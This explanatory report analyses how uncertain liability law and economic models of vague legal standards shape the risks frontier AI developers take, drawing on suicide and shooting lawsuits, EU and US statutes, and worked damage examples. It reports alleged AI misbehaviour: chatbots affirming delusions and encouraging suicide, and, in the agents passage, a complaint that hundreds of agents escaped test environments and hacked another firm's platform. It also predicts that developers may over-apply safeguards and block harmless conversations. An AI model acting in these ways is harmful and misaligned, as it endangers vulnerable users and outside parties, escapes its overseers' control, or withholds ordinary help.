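# How unresolved legal liability affects the risks that frontier AI developers take

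## What is unsettled in the law on harm from AI

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Since 2024, bereaved families, state governments and nonprofit groups have sued several of these companies, and smaller firms that use similar technology, over deaths and other harm that they attribute to AI systems. In most of these disputes, no statute or binding court decision settles whether the developer must pay, or how much. This uncertainty could make a developer more cautious or less cautious, depending partly on what the law leaves open. A firm that might owe billions could test its products harder and release fewer of them. It could also reason that it may never have to pay, or will have to pay only after its competitors have taken the market.

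### How an injury suit works in the United States

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and most of it was made by judges rather than legislatures. The injured person, called the plaintiff, files a complaint stating the alleged facts and legal claims. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every alleged fact were true. If the judge denies the motion, the parties go on to discovery, in which each must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. The defendant may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Trial comes next, and an appeal normally has to wait for the final judgment. At any point the parties can settle,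 which means agreeing to end the suit without a court deciding who was right.

An appeals court's decision sets precedent, which lower courts in the same jurisdiction must follow. Other judges may borrow a trial judge's reasoning or ignore it. A trial ruling has even less authority when a federal judge decides a claim under state law, as often happens when the parties come from different states. The judge must then predict what the state's highest court would decide, and that prediction does not bind the state's courts.

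When a great many people bring similar claims, a court may try single cases early, in what are called bellwether trials. Both sides use the results to estimate what the remaining cases are worth. The litigation over social media and minors works this way. Thousands of families, school districts, states and tribes have sued, and Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* listed a first set of bellwether trials in Los Angeles for January 2026.

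Plaintiffs in the AI cases rely mainly on negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, breached that duty, and thereby caused her injury. Under strict liability, a court can hold the defendant liable "without proof of negligence or ill intent", in the words of JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

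Product liability, the law on harm from defective products, uses both negligence and strict liability. A plaintiff may claim that one item was flawed when it left the factory, that the whole design is dangerous, or that the maker failed to warn. Strict liability for designs is less strict than its name suggests. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California courts have treated a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Weighing risks against benefits means asking what a safer design would have cost, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. The burden of proof still differs from negligence, because the maker has to justify the design once the plaintiff shows that it caused the injury.

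### What courts have not decided

Much of the judicial reasoning so far comes from one case. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the start-up that makes the Character.AI chatbot app, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court for central Florida mostly denied the defendants' motions to dismiss.

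One unsettled question is whether a chatbot is a product. Strict liability applies to products, and Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. Judge Conway treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions within it. The law professor Eric Goldman rejects this distinction in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025). He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves a developer's expression.

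His objection is stronger against some claims than others. A plaintiff can describe a missing age check without quoting any conversation. But the flattery that plaintiffs complain of in ChatGPT consists of what the chatbot wrote, so it is hard to separate the product's design from its content.

Judges in the social media cases have split on whether a platform counts as a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts a California state judge, who dismissed a design claim in 2023 because Facebook was more like a service, with a federal judge who analyzed the platforms function by function. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service". If courts agree, injured users would keep their negligence claims but lose their strict liability claims, which are easier to prove.

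Developers also have two defences that would apply whatever the chatbot is. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Social media companies have defeated many suits with this defence. A chatbot composes its answers, so a developer would have to argue that the words came from someone else, perhaps the user or the people who wrote the training text. Under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, a developer could argue nearly the opposite, that the words are the company's own expression. Character Technologies relied instead on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Goldman notes that this spared the company from taking a position on whether it was the publisher.

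Conway let the company assert its users' rights but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Goldman calls that plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. Garcia's lawyers had argued that a machine without intentions expresses nothing, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Goldman's argument is stronger on this narrow point, but a developer could still lose the case even if the court agreed that the output was speech. The law professor Mary Anne Franks points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the Constitution does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide.

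It is also unsettled when a developer is liable for what its users do to other people. US courts do not ordinarily hold one party responsible for another's crime, but they make exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a special relationship with the attacker. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Nobody knows how far this reasoning applies to a company whose chatbot talks with someone who later attacks others.

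In a lawsuit, a widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense, which the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

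Families sued OpenAI over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, saying that the company was negligent in not telling the police about the attacker. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to the first seven suits, which Michigan Public (2026) covered in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty more people who were present sued in September. A company has a weaker case for saying that it could not have known of a danger if its own monitoring had flagged the person. But if courts decide liability on that basis, developers that monitor their users closely will take on duties that less watchful ones avoid.

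Causation is hardest to prove in a suicide. The plaintiff must show that the death would not have happened without the defendant's wrong, and that the connection is close enough for the law to attach responsibility. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions, such as when the defendant's wrong caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Chat logs give families an unusually full record of what the chatbot wrote. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) that the chatbot had led the boy to believe that a character like his was bound to suffer. But such a log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, and a defendant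 can point to every other influence on the person's life.

Some plaintiffs cite criminal law to simplify their negligence claims. Four of the first eight cases in the California group against OpenAI allege a breach of the state's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Proof that a defendant broke such a statute can stand in for proof of carelessness, but plaintiffs must still prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide the negligence claims case by case. If that is right, a verdict in one case will do little to help a developer estimate its liability for another death.

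### A settled case: Garcia

Character Technologies wanted a higher court to review Conway's ruling at once. A federal defendant has no automatic right to such an appeal after losing a motion to dismiss, but the trial judge can permit it when a debatable point of law controls the case and an early answer might end it sooner. The free-speech organisation FIRE supported the request, warning on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the ruling might otherwise stand unreviewed for years. Conway refused permission on 15 July 2025.

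On 7 January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. JURIST reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit. The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that they disclosed no terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

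The case settled before a jury could weigh the evidence or an appeals court could review the judge's reasoning. The ruling is therefore only one federal trial judge's view of Florida law, formed when she had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true. Goldman had predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would treat the ruling as encouragement to sue. The number of suits did grow, though the spread of chatbots and the publicity around the deaths would also have contributed. The settlement is hard for other developers to interpret because it shows that two companies preferred paying to continuing the litigation, but the amount is secret.

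### An untested doctrine: misuse on a large scale

No US court has decided whether a developer is liable to the victims if a stranger uses its model to injure thousands of people, for example by disabling hospital networks or making a pathogen. Courts reached different results in older cases on mass attacks. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser that they said the bombers had used. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the bombers' crime broke the chain of causation. In 2003, a federal trial judge in New York let ground victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 proceed with their claims against the airlines and Boeing, holding that a hijacking and a crash were foreseeable.

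A frontier developer, like the fertiliser maker, sells something with many innocent uses, but like the airline, it usually keeps control of the system while the attacker is using it and could refuse to serve them. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, gives up that control, and a court might count that decision for or against the developer.

Victims could also claim that the developer aided the attack. The Supreme Court made this difficult in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when it rejected such a claim against a platform that terrorists had used as any member of the public could. In *Garcia*, Conway found that the precedent did not bar the claim that Google had aided Character Technologies, because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to that company. Most users of a public chatbot get no tailored service, so *Taamneh* would probably help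 the developer.

Harm from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, fits these cases even less well, since there may be no human attacker. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups allege that in July hundreds of agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. The groups ask a California court for an injunction, an order to change conduct, but not for damages, so even a complete victory would not settle who compensates the victims of an agent.

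### Pending suits

The largest group of injury cases against a frontier developer is the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431) in San Francisco. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI rushed out a chatbot with persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to affirm whatever users felt, without adequate testing or warnings. Their lawyers, in asking the court to handle the cases together, called the field a "newly emerging mass tort with a paucity of appellate authority". OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, joined twelve cases and froze them, including any challenge to the complaints, until a judge took charge of the whole group. It also named the appeals court that will review the rulings. That court's published decisions bind trial judges throughout California,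 so this group is a likely source of precedent.

Courts may be slow to set precedent. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more in litigation that could last years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

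The same ChatGPT conversations have led to lawsuits in both state and federal court. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user with paranoid delusions, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court (Fortune, 2025), and that case is now part of JCCP 5431. His estate, under its administrator Emily Lyons, sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the Lyons case or pause it until the state case ended. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

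Seeborg reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused a killing is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused a suicide. The company also did not necessarily know of both risks, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide who was at fault, and public reports show no later ruling on fault. The two courts could reach different conclusions about the same chats.

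State governments have also begun suing AI companies. Kentucky brought the first state suit over an AI chatbot in 2026, against Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed, each suing in their own state's courts.

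The states that sued OpenAI in October mainly allege deception. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states accuse the company of promising safety, especially to parents, while selling a harmful product, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim over the testing of autonomous agents. A state that sues over misleading claims can usually seek penalties without proving what caused any one person's death, so these suits could succeed where the families' suits fail. They could also lead to nine different outcomes. As of early December, public reports showed no decision in any of the eight October suits. Google also faces a lawsuit. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* covers a product liability suit that a North Carolina couple brought over Gemini on school laptops.

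### What legislation has settled

The European Union has settled by statute a question that remains unsettled in American law, whether software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) defines software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive. Liability is strict, and the damage covered includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

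The directive leaves some familiar questions open. Its recitals exclude information from what counts as a product, so the distinction Conway drew in Florida between an app and its content matters here too. The directive also does not cover claims for purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The national laws of 27 countries still govern those claims.

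The US Congress has not passed a law on who pays when an AI system injures someone. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed one in September 2025, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. Republicans in Congress had earlier tried to impose a moratorium on state AI laws through a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision in July 2025.

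State laws address only parts of the problem. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still contest causation and foreseeability. Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Senate Bill 53, the California statute aimed at frontier developers, requires the large ones to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the statute gives injured people no new claim for damages, so it leaves compensation for harm from the most capable models to existing case law.

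### Four behaviours that liability can change

A developer facing this uncertainty can adjust its care level, which is how many precautions it takes in an activity, such as testing a model before release or adding safeguards for users in distress. It can also adjust its activity level, which is how much of the risky activity it engages in, measured by how many products it releases and to whom. It chooses whether to license training data, copy it from the open web or get it from websites that distribute pirated books. The legal threat over training data comes mainly from copyright suits. Finally, the developer decides whether to study the harm its products do, keep records of what it finds, and tell users, regulators or the police.

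A firm can grow more cautious in one respect and bolder in another. It might add safeguards to a chatbot but release it to twice as many people, so that each conversation is safer but total injuries still rise. It might also improve a product but study it less. Garcia cited research by Google employees on the dangers of chatbots as evidence that the company knew of a defect, and Conway accepted the inference as plausible. A company's lawyers could take that as a reason to fix such problems early or to have fewer people write them down.

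## How firms respond to a vague legal standard: the economic model

Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that a vague legal standard can make a profit-seeking firm either too cautious or too willing to take risks. They first made the argument in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, and published it as a journal article in 1986. The economist Steven Shavell independently reached a similar result in 1987.

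### From a known standard to an unknown one

Calfee and Craswell describe a firm's conduct with a single number, x, which measures how much risk the firm imposes on other people. Their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. For an AI developer, a higher x could mean fewer weeks of testing or weaker safeguards. B(x) is the firm's benefit from risk level x, and L(x) is the expected harm to other people. Both rise with x, but each further increase in risk adds less benefit and more expected harm than the one before. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes, so it is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million.

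The best level of risk for society, x*, is the one at which B(x) − L(x) is largest. At that level, one more unit of risk adds as much harm as benefit, so B'(x*) = L'(x*), where B' and L' are the rates at which benefit and harm grow as risk increases.

Under a negligence rule, a court sets a limit on how much risk a firm may take, and the firm pays for the harm it causes only if it exceeded that limit. If the limit is x* and the firm knows it, the firm chooses exactly x*. Taking less risk would reduce its profit without saving any damages, because it owes none at x*. Taking more risk would make it pay for all the harm, and beyond x* the extra harm exceeds the extra profit.

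Now suppose that the firm must act before it knows where the court will draw the line. Let F(x) be the chance that the line turns out to lie below x, so that the court holds the firm liable. The firm then maximises its expected profit:

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

A small increase in x changes this profit at the rate B'(x) − F(x)L'(x) − F'(x)L(x), where F' is the rate at which the chance of liability grows. At x*, L' can replace B', which gives:

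P'(x*) = [1 − F(x*)]L'(x*) − F'(x*)L(x*)

The firm gains by taking more risk than is best for society (undercompliance) if this slope is positive, and by taking less (overcompliance) if it is negative.

The term with 1 − F(x*) is an escape effect. The firm may never have to pay, so it ignores some of the additional harm it causes. The term with F'(x*) is a line effect. By taking slightly less risk, the firm improves its chance of staying on the safe side of the legal line, where it would pay nothing. It would then save all of L(x*), which can be far more than the harm that the extra precaution prevents. Older economic models of crime included the escape effect but usually left out the line effect, because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on the police and not on how badly the offender behaved.

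### A worked example

Suppose the firm earns B = 12x − x²/2 and does harm worth L = x², both in millions of dollars. With no law, the firm would choose x = 12, earning $72 million and doing $144 million of harm. The best level for society is x* = 4, where the firm earns $40 million and does $16 million of harm.

Suppose the court's line follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 4 with a standard deviation of s. About two times in three, the line falls within s of 4. The line is as likely to fall above 4 as below it, so F(4) is one half. The escape effect at x* is ½ × 8 = 4. The bell curve's height at its centre is 0.399/s, so the line effect is 0.399/s × 16, or 6.38/s. The slope is therefore 4 − 6.38/s, which is negative when s is below about 1.6 and positive when s is above that.

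| Spread of the court's line (s) | Risk the firm chooses | Chance of liability | Firm's expected profit | Risk chosen if it pays only for the excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known line) | 4.00 | 0% | 40.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.57 | 20% | 34.0 | 4.49 |
| 1 | 3.73 | 39% | 32.3 | 4.73 |
| 1.6 | 4.00 | 50% | 32.0 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 4.44 | 56% | 32.4 | 5.20 |

When the firm knows roughly where the line is, a little extra care greatly improves its chance of owing nothing, so it is too cautious. As the spread grows, the same care improves that chance less and less, until the escape effect outweighs the incentive to take extra care. With an enormous spread, the court's decision becomes a coin toss that the firm cannot influence, and the firm chooses a risk level of 6. The moderate errors in the table cause little loss to society, about 0.1 at s = 1 and 0.3 at s = 3 out of a possible 24, while the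 coin toss causes a loss of 6.

The simulations in the 1986 article show the same pattern. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, recalculated one of them, in which the best level is 500. The firm's choice falls to 407 at a spread of 100, returns to 500 at 400, and rises to 626 at 1,000.

Unbiased errors therefore do not cancel out. In an appendix, Calfee and Craswell consider harm that is proportional to x, as when x is the probability of an accident of fixed size. If the court's errors are symmetric around x*, overcaution is then the usual result, unless x* is so close to zero that society's best policy is to remove nearly all the risk. A second appendix drops the assumption that firms are risk-neutral. A risk-averse firm will pay more to reduce its chance of liability, which increases overcaution or reduces undercompliance.

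Raskolnikov, a tax law professor at Columbia, objects that the model is of little use where nobody knows x*. He would instead ask how likely a court is to approve of the firm's conduct. The ambiguity largely disappears by that measure. In the recalculated simulation, the chance of approval falls from 99% at a spread of 10 to 45% at a spread of 1,000. He also expects compliance to decline over time while a standard stays vague, because clients press their lawyers to approve cheaper and cheaper positions.

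His objection has force for AI, since nobody has established how much risk from a chatbot is worth accepting. But the two effects can still be compared without knowing x*. If one more unit of risk adds less to a firm's expected damages than to the harm, the firm is taking too much risk, whatever x* is. The model's requirement that the firm know the odds is harder to meet. A railway in 1985 could look at a century of verdicts, whereas an AI developer has to guess the shape of F as well as where the line falls.

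### What the firm has to pay for

The line effect depends on a jump in what the firm owes when it crosses the line. In the example, a firm at 4.1 facing a line at 4 pays for all 16.8 of the harm it causes, although its excess risk added only 0.8. Calfee and Craswell call this a full damage rule. Under an incremental damage rule, the firm would pay only the 0.8, which is L(x) minus the harm that lawful conduct would have caused anyway.

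With incremental damages, a firm that falls just short of the standard pays almost nothing, so it has no reason to add a safety margin. The line effect disappears and the slope at x* becomes [1 − F(x*)]L'(x*), which is never negative, so uncertainty leads only to undercompliance. The last column of the table shows the firm taking too much risk at every spread above zero.

Calfee and Craswell say that courts often award incremental damages, which cover only the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, when they know how much harm that would have been. When a defendant's level of risk changes the probability of an accident, courts sometimes make a careless defendant pay for every accident that follows. The law of causation can restore the incremental rule. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) note in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* that if a firm owes damages only for accidents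 that proper care would have prevented, its expected liability equals only the excess harm.

The damage rule also affects how courts should adjust damages when firms sometimes escape liability. The traditional advice is to divide damages by the chance of punishment, so that a firm that escapes half the time pays double when it is caught. In the example, doubling is correct under incremental damages but far too much under full damages. To make the firm choose 4 under full damages, a court should award 77% of the harm when s = 1 and 131% when s = 3. Large punitive awards could therefore worsen overcaution where the standard is only slightly vague.

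Under strict liability, the firm pays L(x) however careful it was, so it maximises B(x) − L(x) and chooses x* without having to guess what a court considers reasonable. This works only if the firm is sure to pay. If it has an even chance of paying for everything or nothing, whatever it does, it chooses 6, as in the coin-toss example.

### When uncertainty costs the firm money

A firm may dislike vague law without becoming more careful because of it. In the table, the firm's expected profit is lowest at a spread of 1.6, which is also the spread at which its choice is best for society. Beyond that point, more vagueness raises both the firm's expected profit and the risk it takes.

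Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) examined when uncertainty makes a risk-neutral firm worse off in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. They distinguish uncertainty about what the law requires, what the facts are, whether a violation will be detected, and how large the sanction will be. Uncertainty about the law or the facts always hurts the firm if enforcement is targeted, meaning that worse violations are more likely to be penalized. It also hurts the firm if penalties grow with the seriousness of the violation.

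Their example is a livestock farm that must decide how much of its waste to capture. Suppose it captures 50%, and its chance of a penalty equals any shortfall from the legal requirement. If the law clearly requires 50%, the farm faces no penalty. If the requirement is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, 50% still matches the average requirement, but the farm's overall chance of a penalty rises to 10%. This is because it has a 20% chance of a penalty if the requirement is 70%, and gets no reward for capturing more than necessary if it is 30%.

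Unlike doubt about the legal standard, doubt about detection or the size of the sanction matters to a risk-neutral firm only if it changes the average, because a chance of a higher fine offsets an equal chance of a lower one. Vague law can even benefit a firm that needs advance permission from a cautious regulator. If the regulator approves only proposals that exceed what it thinks the law requires by a wide margin, the firm gains from the possibility of a very lenient reading, while a reading already strict enough to block its proposal does no further harm by becoming stricter.

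As evidence, Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions. Three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. This fits the theory, but the businesses did not have to pay higher taxes as a result of their answer. Baker and Raskolnikov also acknowledge that firms may dislike uncertainty for other reasons, such as cautious managers or fear of bankruptcy.

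Not all AI companies prefer legal certainty. *Regulating emerging technologies*, a study of how the European Union drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, found that smaller firms wanted certainty, while larger and influential developers often preferred uncertainty. If they expected targeted enforcement, the large developers should prefer certainty too. They may not expect such enforcement, or they may expect to influence how regulators later interpret a vague rule.

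### The case for some vagueness

Calfee and Craswell assume that every firm has the same costs and benefits. If firms differ, one clear standard suits few of them. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci model firms whose precaution costs differ but which all face the same standard, set for the average firm. When the standard is clear, most firms do exactly what it requires. In their numerical example, this includes every firm whose precautions cost up to four times the average. A firm whose precautions cost a quarter of the average should take twice as much care as the standard requires, but it has no reason to exceed the standard.

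Vagueness breaks up this bunching because no level of care is certain to be enough. Firms take more precautions against liability when precautions are cheap for them and fewer when they are expensive. In the example, a little vagueness raises the total cost of accidents and precautions, a moderate amount lowers it almost to the ideal, and a great deal raises it again by weakening every firm's incentives. In the published version, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026) conclude that uncertainty worsens incentives for firms with moderate costs and improves them for firms with very low or very high costs, so the overall effect depends on the mix of firms.

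Vagueness can also lead firms to act on private knowledge of their own costs. A firm told to take "reasonable" care may estimate what is reasonable from its own situation. If it finds precautions cheap, it infers that other firms do too and that courts will expect a lot of care. This belief about the law is mistaken, but it moves the firm towards the level of care that suits its own costs.

That inference depends on a firm knowing little about other firms, but frontier developers are few and watch each other closely. The inference can also be wrong. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a rule against "abnormally dangerous" activities. A firm that does dangerous work every day may think its own level of danger is normal and so underestimate its liability. Self-serving bias, the habit of believing that the law permits whatever is profitable, would also lead firms to underestimate their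 liability.

*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) gives another reason why legal uncertainty can raise social welfare. A regulator wants to stop a practice where it does more harm than good, but cannot see how much each firm gains from it. Under a clear threshold, every firm below it goes ahead, even for a trivial gain, and firms above it stop unless their gain exceeds the penalty. If the threshold is slightly uncertain, a firm just below it risks a penalty and drops the practice if it gains little, while a firm just above it might escape one and continues if it gains a lot. In Lang's simulations, the best amount of uncertainty raised social welfare by 30% to 305%.

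Lang counts a firm's private gain as a gain to society, at least in part. This assumption is reasonable when the gain comes from lower costs or a better product. It is less convincing when a developer gains mainly by releasing a model before its rivals and taking their customers, because the rivals lose what the developer gains. A vague legal standard would then fail to deter the companies with the most to gain from a race.

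### Which AI harms fit which case

The line effect should be strongest where a developer can identify a precaution that courts are likely to care about, such as age checks. Judge Conway treated their absence from Character.AI as a possible product defect, and adding them improves a developer's odds in court at moderate cost. The same is true of the suicide protocols that California now requires for companion chatbots. The model predicts that developers will adopt both precautions quickly, and perhaps apply them so strictly that they block harmless conversations. Nobody can say how much flattery from a chatbot a jury would tolerate, so the spread is wider for flattery and the escape effect matters more.

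Some defences, which could include Section 230 and the First Amendment, would clear a developer however careless it had been. Calfee and Craswell analyse a similar defence, contributory negligence, which defeats a claim because the victim was careless. The firm's own care does not change its chance of escaping liability this way, so the defence adds to the escape effect and weakens the line effect. In the worked example with s = 1, the firm chooses 3.73, which is too cautious. If it also has an even chance of winning on such a defence, it moves to about 4.8, which is too risky. A 23% chance is enough to cancel the overcaution. Several of the questions that courts have left most open for AI concern defences of this kind, and this uncertainty encourages risk-taking.

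The dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, by contrast, reduces both overcaution and undercompliance. If p is the chance that true strict liability applies, and negligence applies otherwise, the slope at x* is 1 − p times its value under negligence alone. The benefit is smaller in practice because the risk-benefit test for product designs makes the legal standard uncertain again.

Causation matters most in the suicide cases. A death is an indivisible harm, so a developer that loses will probably pay for all of it, much as it would under a full-damages rule. But if juries require proof that a reasonable safeguard would have saved the person, developers will on average pay only for the additional deaths their carelessness caused. This is the incremental rule, under which uncertainty never leads firms to take too much care.

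Monitoring users can reverse the line effect, which depends on Calfee and Craswell's assumption that precautions lower the chance of liability. If courts hold developers liable for what their monitoring reveals, as the Tumbler Ridge families are asking them to, better monitoring prevents some harm but makes a finding of liability more likely when harm occurs. A developer would then have two reasons to monitor users less closely.

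A developer also chooses how many users to serve, a choice Calfee and Craswell set aside. If the figures in the table describe one unit of business, a firm that meets a known standard earns 40 per unit and pays nothing for the remaining 16 of harm, so it expands too far. With a spread of 1, it expects to pay about 5.5 in damages per unit, which makes expansion less attractive. Uncertain liability can therefore limit how much a developer expands even where it does little to make the developer more careful.

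Developers often choose between distinct options for training data, such as licensing a book or copying it. With only two options, a firm cannot add a safety margin by being slightly more careful, so it copies if the saving exceeds the damages multiplied by the chance of losing in court. If courts treat some ways of copying more harshly than others, the firm again has a reason to choose a safer method, such as scanning a purchased copy instead of downloading from a shadow library (a website that distributes pirated books).

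Catastrophic misuse comes closest to the exception in Calfee and Craswell's appendix. The best level of risk, x*, that a model will help someone make a pathogen is presumably very near zero, and the older cases on mass attacks give little indication of where a court would draw the line. The range of standards a court might apply is therefore wide compared with x*, and the escape effect is likely to dominate. Larger damages do not change that balance when harm is proportional to the probability of an accident, because the size of the accident multiplies both effects equally. Even a developer that could pay in full would then take too much risk, and damages from such an attack could easily exceed what any developer can pay.

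## Why large possible damages may fail to deter

In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm that loses in court pays everything it owes as soon as the harm occurs. A real developer may be unable to pay in full, or may pay years later, after the product has earned large profits. It can also settle the cases it expects to lose, lobby for a more lenient law, or avoid learning facts that a plaintiff would need to prove.

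### Damages beyond what a firm can pay

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Owing $100,000 is no worse for that person than owing $30,000, because either debt would take all their money. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on its safety.

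Suppose an injurer with assets A spends c on care, and the chance of an accident causing harm H is then p(c). The best level of spending for society minimises c + p(c)H. Under strict liability, if A is less than H, a risk-neutral injurer minimises c + p(c)A instead, because it can't pay more than it has. It therefore spends too little on care.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives figures for an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The initial risk is 2%. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The last three columns of the table show, in millions of dollars, the cost of each regime plus the damages the developer should expect to pay under strict liability.

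| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total if the developer has $5 billion | Total if it has $30 billion | Total if it can pay all $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 310 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 200 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 230 | 400 |

The developer with $5 billion picks the basic regime, for a total cost of $60 million. Society bears the whole harm, so its costs are those in the last column, where the comprehensive regime's is the lowest.

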